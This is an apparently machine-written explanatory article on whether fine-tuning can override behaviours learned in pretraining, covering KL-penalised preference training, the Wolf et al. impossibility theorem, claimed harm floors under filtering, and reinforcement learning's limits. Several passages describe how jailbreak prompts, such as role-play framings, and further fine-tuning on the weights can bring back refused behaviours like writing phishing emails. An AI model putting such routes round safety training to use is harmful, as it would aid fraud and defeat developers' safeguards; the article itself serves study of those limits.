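# Theoretical limits on how far fine-tuning can override behaviours learned in pretraining

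## What it would mean for fine-tuning to override pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. They then fine-tune it on far less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines requests that could lead to harm. Since 2023, several research groups have proved, under stated assumptions, that fine-tuning cannot fully override what a model learned in pretraining. Others have run experiments to see how much of it remains after fine-tuning.

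The question matters for safety because developers rely heavily on fine-tuning to keep models from helping with fraud or weapons-making, and the pretraining text covers both. If the ability to help survives fine-tuning, a cleverly worded prompt may bring it back, and so may a short training run by anyone who has downloaded the model. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities but have "significant limitations".

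### From base model to aligned model

Pretraining fits a probability distribution over text. A model whose weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) are $\theta$ gives a text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ the probability

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

and training nudges the weights so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. The outcome is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives an example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplies George W. Bush and then runs on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both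 models had the fact; fine-tuning changed what came out around it.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective and swaps the data for example conversations with good answers. Preference training works from comparisons instead. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers, and a reward model (usually a copy of the language model with a different output) learns to turn such choices into a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods pursue the same goal, a high score minus a charge for moving away from the starting model:

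$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \lambda \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model}).$$

The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In practice the starting model is a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning, but for most of the theory it can be thought of as the base model. The optimum has an exact formula, which reweights the starting model's probabilities. An aligned model here means one that has been fine-tuned with the aim of making it helpful and safe, whether or not that succeeded.

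Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all their training data. They used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then, for the chat version of the model, about 2.15 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 260,000 for DPO. About 110,000 of the supervised prompts (5%) came from safety datasets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning at 45 billion tokens, or one for every 130 in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also adjust the weights in smaller steps. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then ran DPO on 150,000 pairs of answers with a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 5,000 times smaller than in pretraining.

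These ratios don't directly show a limit on fine-tuning, because a small amount of data can change behaviour a great deal if all of it favours the same change. Lambert puts fine-tuning at only about 5% of the computing used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but he expects its share to keep growing. He also rejects the view that fine-tuning affects only style.

### One request, three answers

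Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for phishing emails, messages that pose as a bank or an employer in order to steal passwords. The web is full of such emails and of articles that reproduce them, so the base model can write one. A refusal is the trained behaviour of declining a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to do what developers trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a malicious character. With invented figures, and only three possible answers, the probabilities might look like this:

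| Answer | Base model | Aligned model, plain request | Aligned model, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the email | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Refuses | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Wanders off the subject | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

KL divergence measures how far one such column lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over answers $y$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

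in units called nats. With the aligned model as $P$ and the base model as $Q$, both on the plain request, the sum is $0.01 \ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.98 \ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.30)$, or about 2.16 nats. The order matters: swap the two models and the result is 3.25.

If the aligned model instead refuses with probability 1, its divergence from the base model rises only to $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats. This is 0.14 nats more than for a model that writes the email once in a hundred requests. The two models differ greatly in safety, because a fraudster who sends the request a hundred times to the model that sometimes complies has a 63% chance of getting at least one email. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of rare failures, even though it measures overall change well.

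The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. In the direction that preference training uses, the KL penalty for dropping an answer the base model sometimes gives is finite, as the figure of 2.30 shows, but the penalty for adding an answer to which the base model gives probability zero is infinite, because the formula then divides by zero. The last step of a real network, however, turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic every string of tokens is in the support, including gibberish. An argument that depends only on whether a probability is zero therefore applies equally to an answer with a chance of one in $10^{40}$ and an answer with a chance of one in ten.

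### Four senses of "override"

Someone who claims that fine-tuning has overridden a behaviour may mean any of four things:

1. The behaviour is absent on ordinary inputs: people who ask in the usual ways do not get it.
2. It is absent under every prompt: no input at all brings it out.
3. It stays absent after further fine-tuning, when someone trains the model again on other data.
4. It is gone from the network itself: the model would have to learn it afresh.

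The phishing model can pass any one of the first three tests and still fail the next. If the developer sends it a thousand plain requests and it refuses them all, that is good evidence about ordinary inputs, but it only shows that the failure rate on them is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Published models do not refuse this consistently. The 32-billion-parameter chat model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 92.1 out of 100 on their safety benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning and 89.5 at the end of training.

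A model fine-tuned to refuse to write phishing emails may still write one when a user asks for a scene in which a con artist drafts an email to a bank's customers. Testing can't rule this out, because a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, the size Liu and colleagues use, allows around $10^{511}$ different prompts of a hundred tokens. Testers can find a jailbreak, but they would need a proof to show that none exists. This is one reason theorists have concentrated on the sense of "override" in which no prompt can bring the behaviour back.

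Suppose the developer closes every such route. A criminal with a copy of the weights can still fine-tune the model on a few hundred phishing emails, and the refusals may disappear. Losing a fine-tuned behaviour through further fine-tuning on other data is called reversal. It makes little sense to test only whether reversal is possible, because even a network that had never seen a phishing email could learn to write one. But we can measure how much training reversal takes. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make models resist tampering, does this with medical knowledge. It fine-tunes a protected model on medical papers and measures how much training the model needs to predict them as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. If the phishing model needs nearly as much training as a fresh network, the protection is about as good as it can be. If it needs only a few minutes, the model had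 kept the ability to write phishing emails.

Overriding a behaviour could mean suppressing it or removing it. Suppression makes the behaviour rare but leaves the network able to produce it, whereas after removal the network would have to learn it again. The two can look identical to someone who sees only the network's outputs.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour long before it erodes the underlying ability. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. In the models' output, the omitted expansions soon fell from half of all uses to nearly none. Yet the models still represented an omitted expansion almost exactly as they represented its permitted synonyms,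 and could still use it as context for predicting what came next. That ability decayed only after fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer.

The same researchers pretrained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in well under a hundred training steps. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it while the internal representations were intact, but relearned it much less easily once those representations had begun to decay.

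Luo and colleagues trace the slow decay to random noise that accumulates in the weights during training, rather than to continuing pressure against the deleted material. When they added a penalty that held the weights close to their pretrained values, suppression came just as fast, but the underlying representation could survive. In these experiments, removal was a side effect of drifting far enough from the pretrained network. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models. The experiments cover supervised fine-tuning on a narrower slice of the pretraining data, not reinforcement learning, and in two larger code-writing models the pattern appeared only in some cases.

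Removing an ability from a model's weights would prevent the model from using it on ordinary inputs and under nearly every prompt. The exception is a prompt that teaches the ability, such as one that contains ten phishing emails and asks for an eleventh. But a model that does not show the ability under any prompt may still have it in its weights, and a few training steps could make it usable again.

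### How to read an impossibility theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved the best-known result in this field in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, using a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. Their main assumption is that the model's output can be written as a blend of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. The bad component must have some weight above zero, however small, and the two must remain measurably different as the text gets longer. Under these conditions, some prompt will make the model behave, on average, almost as badly as the bad component alone.

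The conclusion follows from the premises, so any objection has to be to one of them. It is easy to accept that some weight remains on bad behaviour if the network never gives anything a probability of exactly zero. The premise most open to dispute is that a real model divides into two components that stay distinct from sentence to sentence, which is an empirical claim about language models.

Wolf and colleagues' result concerns prompts, so it has no bearing on whether a behaviour would return under further fine-tuning. It also does not rule out removing a behaviour. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a method which attenuates an undesired behaviour without removing it altogether is not safe against adversarial prompts. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, take impossibility theorems of this kind to suggest that removing a behaviour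 without harming general capabilities "may be fundamentally unachievable". That may be true, but it is a stronger claim than Wolf and colleagues proved, and it needs its own evidence.

A proof that a misaligning prompt exists does not show that an attacker could find or use it. A lock with a twenty-digit code has a combination that opens it, but a thief who tries a million codes a second will need about 1.6 million years on average to find it. A misaligning prompt could be just as impractical to find. It could also be longer than the model can read, or require knowledge of the model's internal probabilities to work out. Wolf and colleagues narrow the gap between existence and practical use with a proof that gives a recipe for the prompt, which they used to make real models from the LLaMA family misbehave. The recipe still requires text, computing time and access to the model, and how much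 it requires matters far more to an attacker than whether a prompt exists. People were also talking chatbots into playing malicious characters without the help of any theorem, and a proof that jailbreaks must be long under one set of assumptions would be no comfort if a short one already worked.

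## Preference training as a reweighting of the base model

Preference training optimises a model for average reward minus the KL penalty. For each prompt, the ideal model's probability of giving an answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Neither step can turn a positive probability into zero, so the aligned model can still give any answer that the base model could. The mathematics is correct, but it supports weaker conclusions about safety than some researchers have drawn from it.

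### The formula for the optimum

Fix a prompt, and write $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ for the base model's probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ for the answer's reward. Of all possible distributions over answers, the one that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$P^*(y) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Statisticians call this a tilted distribution. The normaliser $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which starts from the quantity that a candidate model $P$ should maximise:

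$$J(P) = \sum_y P(y)\, r(y) - \lambda \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

$$J(P) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*).$$

The first term is the same for every candidate $P$. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $P$ equals $P^*$ and positive otherwise, so $P^*$ is the only optimum.

The algebra is older than language models, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gave it a Bayesian interpretation that later papers took up. It treats the base model as a prior belief, the factor $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ as evidence, and the aligned model as the updated belief. In this interpretation, the KL penalty keeps the model's text varied. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, which the paper connects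 to the repetitive, less fluent text that earlier researchers got by maximising reward alone.

The exponential of a finite number is always positive. A reward of −1,000 makes an answer fantastically unlikely but leaves it in the support.

A developer can give some texts a probability of exactly zero by changing the target. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never swear. The developer multiplies the base probability of every clean text by 1 and of every text with a swear word by 0, then rescales. A program can sample from this distribution by discarding any answer that contains a swear word and generating another. This works for swearing because a program can detect it with a word list, but nobody has a rule for identifying every text that would help a fraudster.

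### A worked example with two kinds of answer

Suppose that on some prompt the base model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, and that every harmful answer scores $g$ less than every harmless one. The normaliser cancels when we take the ratio of harmful to harmless probability, which leaves

$$\text{odds of harm after training} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{-g/\lambda}.$$

With a reward gap of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model gives harmful answers nine times in ten, the odds fall from 9 to about 0.0004, or about one harmful answer in 2,450.

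If the base model gives harmful answers with probability $p$, a model that gives none must have a KL divergence of at least $-\ln(1-p)$ from it. The model that reaches this minimum keeps the harmless answers in the base model's proportions and scales their probabilities up by $1/(1-p)$. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, proves the equivalent result for correct and incorrect solutions.

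| Base model's probability of harm | Smallest KL divergence that removes all harm | Probability of harm after training with $g = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 nats | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.9 | 2.3 nats | 1 in 2,450 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 nats | 1 in 23 |

In the phishing example, the base model wrote the email with probability 0.60. Training the model to never write it would require a KL divergence of at least 0.92 nats from the base model. Training it to always refuse requires 2.30 nats, because the off-topic answers must also become refusals.

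The optimum does not remove harm completely because the penalty per unit of harm removed is highest for the last traces. In the middle row of the table, going from one harmful answer in 2,450 to none would raise the average reward by 0.00041 and the penalty by 0.00045, a slight net loss. Harm falls to zero only in the limit as the reward gap goes to infinity or $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Either change has a large effect long before that limit. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.05 reduces the same model's rate of harmful answers from one in 2,450 to one in 54 million, so the KL penalty does little to stop training from suppressing harmful answers on a prompt like this.

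The formula also determines which harmful answers remain. Wu and colleagues point out that answers with equal rewards all change in probability by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. An ideally trained model's failures would therefore resemble the base model's common ones but be rarer.

### How much reward a given divergence can buy

Researchers had noticed by 2022 that average reward tends to rise with the square root of the KL divergence as training goes on. Korbak and colleagues conceded that their Bayesian account did not explain the pattern. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that it is a ceiling:

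$$\text{reward gain} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how widely rewards vary among the base model's answers. The proof assumes that rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve of width $\sigma$.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the ceiling with an exact value. The group, who work at Apple, take the logarithm of the tilted formula, average it once over the aligned model's answers and once over the base model's, and subtract. The normaliser drops out, leaving

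$$\text{reward gain} = \lambda \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P^*) \right].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. In the example with $p = 0.9$, these are 2.30 and 6.70 nats. Multiplying their sum by 0.1 gives a gain of 0.90, which matches the direct calculation, in which the harmful share falls by almost 0.9 and each answer that changes from harmful to harmless gains 1. The square-root bound, with the standard $\sigma$ of one half for rewards that span a range of 1, would allow a gain of 1.07, which is more than is possible. The two results agree when rewards are normally distributed with the same variance before and after training.

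The Jeffreys formula needs the ideal aligned model, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance over the base model's answers:

$$\text{reward gain} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(r(y),\; \frac{e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}\right).$$

The second quantity is the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. A developer can estimate the ceiling before training by sampling answers from the base model and scoring them. If all of the base model's answers to a prompt get the same score, the ceiling is zero at every value of $\lambda$.

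The Apple group then measured how close real methods come to the limit. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For summarisation, they used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on Reddit posts. They compared DPO with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and with best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. They estimated the limit from 10,000 answers per prompt and tested best-of-N with N up to 10,000.

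| Method | Best reward gain, safety | Best reward gain, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

On safety, GRPO and PPO reached about three quarters of the limit and DPO about 60%. (The PPO figure for summaries leaves out two noisier runs, which reached about 0.21.)

Best-of-N's near-perfect score at the top of the range is partly a product of the estimation method. When $\lambda$ is very small, an estimate based on 10,000 samples puts nearly all its weight on the best one, which is the sample best-of-N would choose. The estimated divergence also cannot exceed $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21 nats, so the true curve may extend further than the measured one. The agreement at smaller divergences is better evidence. Best-of-N also takes far too much compute to deploy at that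 scale, and it would offer little protection against a prompt that made nearly all N answers harmful.

The shortfall of the other methods is harder to dismiss, although results depend heavily on the training settings. Across 13 settings of PPO on the safety task, the best gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084. The limit also treats each prompt separately, whereas training must find one set of weights for all of them. Both starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments measure distance from that stage, not from pretraining. Average reward is a poor guide to rare failures, since a gain of 2.1 out of a possible 2.8 could leave many harmful answers or hardly any.

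### Why real training falls short of the formula

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. As bad answers become rarer, there are fewer of them to correct. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the continuations were so short, they could calculate the exact total probability of those containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words.

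PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm quickly cut the probability of low-reward answers, then made little further progress. Zhao and colleagues' method trains a second model to generate such answers and lowers the first model's probability of giving them. It reached a much lower probability with almost the same average reward. The main comparison used no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused the stall. In this case, at least, the apparent lower limit on bad behaviour came from how the algorithms gathered their samples.

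Good answers that the base model rarely gives cause a similar problem. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses training on a fixed batch of the base model's answers, each weighted by its reward. An answer missing from the batch has no weight to increase, and training on the same batch again does not help. If only one answer in a thousand is harmless, a batch of 10,000 contains about ten useful examples. The 6.9 nats in the last row of the earlier table is the natural logarithm of 1,000, so a large divergence is also a sign that many samples will be needed to find useful examples.

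Errors in the reward model matter more than either problem, because the formula puts the reward in an exponent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in an answer's reward multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$. Suppose one type of harmful answer should score 1 below a refusal, but the reward model overrates it by 1.2 and so scores it 0.2 above. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of that answer against a refusal rise about sevenfold instead of falling 22,000-fold. Halving $\lambda$ makes the rise 55-fold. A weaker penalty therefore suppresses harmful answers that the reward model scores below a refusal, but amplifies any that it scores above one.

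The usual way of training reward models leaves room for such errors, because the reward model learns only from differences within each pair of answers. If annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, the comparisons don't determine how the two groups should score relative to each other. Adding 5 to the reward of every helpful answer would fit the data equally well. But the gap between helping and refusing is the quantity $g$ that determines how much harm remains. Averaging several reward models shrinks their independent errors as one over the square root of the number of models, but doesn't reduce an error that they share.

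### The claim of a "harm floor"

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, build a broader argument on the fact that the tilted formula never reaches zero. They call a training method support-preserving if every answer with positive probability before training still has positive probability afterwards. Their first theorem states that if the base model gives harmful answers some probability, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by positive factors, then the aligned model also gives harmful answers some probability. The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from its assumptions.

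They then add a safety filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt, and argue that some harm must get through. A filter that replaces every answter with a refusal lets nothing through, so the claim can hold only for filters that must return one of the model's own answers. One theorem gives a lower bound on the remaining harm proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the harmful category and $m$ is the number of queries, so the bound shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. Another gives a fixed lower bound, but for models specially constructed to hide the harmful feature with cryptography. It is unclear what this implies for harmful content that isn't hidden, such as a phishing email, which a filter can read.

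Dutt and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took prompts about cybersecurity and from a public safety dataset, put filters around several models, and let each filter query the model up to 64 times before choosing an answer. With the most effective of their three main filters, which picks the candidate with the lowest risk score, the share of harmful answers fell as follows:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
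|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Dutt and colleagues interpret these figures as a plateau above zero, which they call a harm floor. The smallest model's rate flattens, but the largest model's rate halves when the number of queries rises sixteenfold, then falls by another quarter when the number rises fourfold. A rate inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of queries would fall by 50% and then 29%, and would keep falling towards zero. With only three points, we cannot determine whether the largest model's rate has a floor.

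The labels are another weakness. A program marked answers as harmful if they contained signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or terms associated with exploits, and did not contain a strong refusal. A harmless lesson on network security could easily count as harmful. If the program mislabels the same kinds of answer every time, the measured rate of harmful answers will level off above zero even when the real rate does not. The filters also relied on keyword scores, so a plateau may reflect only a mismatch between sets of keywords. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation and that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

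The experiment also tested only models that had already gone through safety training, not base models, so the results cannot show how much harmful behaviour survived from pretraining. They are still useful because they show that simple filters do not catch everything.

A measured failure rate of zero would not have settled the matter either, since clean samples only put an upper limit on the true rate. Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 clean samples, the 95% confidence limit is about 0.00037.

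### Why "never zero" says little about pretraining

The strongest objection to the support-preserving argument is that the argument applies to any language model, even an untrained one. The exponential in the network's last step, called a softmax, gives every possible next token a positive probability, so every string of tokens is in the support.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) illustrates how a sequence can be in a model's support without having been in its training data. A tokenizer splits a given text in only one way, although other token sequences would spell out the same characters. The training data contains none of these other sequences, yet the softmax gives each of them some probability.

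An untrained network with a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens, all roughly equally likely, would produce a particular 200-token phishing email with a probability of about $10^{-1022}$. Because that probability is above zero, the email is in the network's support, and no preference training with finite rewards could remove it. But the network has learned nothing about phishing. A positive probability therefore cannot be evidence that a model learned something in pretraining, and it cannot show that the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour have survived fine-tuning.

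Pretraining changes the probability of that email, but even if it raised the average probability of each token to one in five, the exact email would still have a probability of only about $10^{-140}$. There are so many possible phishing emails, however, that their combined probability could be 0.60. It therefore makes sense to measure the total probability of all answers that would do the same harm and compare it with a threshold that matters in practice. Wu and colleagues do this for correct solutions, adding up the probability of every correct answer to a question and checking whether the total exceeds a chosen level.

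The right threshold depends on how many people use the model. Zhao and colleagues note that a deployed model may receive billions of queries, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times. That may be tolerable if the answer helps someone steal a password, but it may not be if the answer helps someone make a weapon. A probability of $10^{-1022}$ is effectively zero for any purpose.

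The effect of training also depends on how the base model responds to the prompt, because the formula multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor wherever the reward gap and $\lambda$ are the same. With a gap of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, if the base model would answer a request harmfully one time in a hundred, the ideally trained model almost never does. If a user finds a prompt on which the base model would be harmful 999,999 times in a million, the ideally trained model is still harmful 98% of the time. Real training may do better or worse on such a prompt, because it optimises the average over the prompts in its training set, and the formula does not determine how the network behaves on any others.

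## Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond what the base model does

The tilted formula ties the aligned model to the base model through the KL penalty, but developers who train models on maths and coding problems often weaken that penalty or drop it. Much of the tie remains even then, because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generated itself. It is therefore hard to teach a model something it almost never does, but much easier to stop it from doing something it does often, which is what safety training usually attempts.

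### Why a rare answer stays rare

Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a problem with probability one in a million. The chance that 10,000 sampled answers include at least one right one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

so 99 out of 100 training runs of that size would never see a success. An even chance of seeing one takes about 693,000 samples.

GRPO draws a group of answers to the same problem and scores each by its reward minus the group's average. If one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer scores +15/16 and the others score −1/16 each, so training makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

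Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a reinforcement learning run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, in which a player might face a locked chest with a key and a hammer available. The key normally works four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. They controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 102,400 attempts per run.

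When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. The hammer's already small probability even fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the hammer and win. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. At the one-in-232 level, raising the budget four- or eightfold let 15 of 20 runs succeed, as the count had predicted. Rarity therefore increases the training needed to learn a behaviour but doesn't make learning it impossible. If the same count held for the one-in-a-million answer, a run would need about 35 million attempts for a 50% chance of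 success. This estimate is rough because the largest of these models had 85 million parameters and the threshold varied with model size and learning rate.

The experiment also showed that an answer a model almost never gives to one prompt can become common if the same habit is rewarded on others, so reasoning about one prompt at a time can be misleading. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of the nine test rules, and in 53 it learned to switch on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had picked up a general habit of trying the alternative tool from successes elsewhere.

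### Training without a KL penalty

Dropping the penalty does not change where training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, the replicator equation, to predict how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, with $c$ for the speed of learning and $\bar r$ for the current average reward,

$$\frac{dp(y)}{dt} = c\, p(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr).$$

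A behaviour's share grows in proportion to both its current share and how far its reward exceeds the average. The solution to this equation is the same tilted formula, with the amount of training, $ct$, in place of $1/\lambda$. The Beam developers fitted one constant to a single run and then predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. They started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Its behaviours helped to predict those of the final model, although reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common they were.

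Under this equation, raising a behaviour from one in a million to even odds takes exactly as much training as the reverse, because the odds change by a factor of a million either way. Sampling breaks this symmetry, because a useful answer that starts at one in a million is so rarely sampled that training hardly ever begins to reinforce it. By contrast, training can make a common harmful answer much rarer before progress stalls, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

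In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current answers, also keeps the model close to its starting point. They trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO and no KL penalty. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while the supervised models' scores on those benchmarks fell sharply for similar gains. Models tended to forget more when their KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, was larger. A curve fitted to that divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

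Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these features. Both methods that used the model's own answers stayed close to the starting model, whether or not they penalised wrong answers, while both that used outside answers moved further away.

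They also proved a theorem for a simplified case with finitely many answers and a reward of 0 or 1. It shows that policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, converges to the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among all those that always earn the reward. The theorem assumes that the model can represent any blend of two distributions it can already represent, which may not be true of real networks. The smallest divergence can still be large. It is 13.8 nats if the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts.

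*RL's Razor* mainly examines what training leaves unchanged. If safety training by reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, a model that learns to refuse will keep most of its other abilities. However, Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals, and they leave open whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### Coverage and pass@k

Researchers give each model many attempts at the same problems to find out whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$.

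Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 63%, but pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 70%.

Coverage is the more general idea that a model gives good answers enough probability for them to turn up in a feasible number of samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile,

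$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\pi(y)} \ge N\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a distribution of good answers and $\hat\pi$ is the model. This is the chance that a good answer is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under $\pi$, so a low value is better. If an expert always gives an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts, the profile is 1 at $N = 10{,}000$, the worst possible value, and 0 at $N$ = two million.

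Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". The difference matters because best-of-N samples from a fixed model, while reinforcement learning changes what the model samples. Best-of-N would have failed on the rule where the model never tried the hammer.

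### Sharpening or new ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

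A KL penalty cannot explain the result, because Yue and colleagues also ran controlled experiments without one. Adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain it either. The researchers read the base model's working on the 25 hardest problems it had solved from the school maths dataset GSM8K, and found at least one valid solution for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

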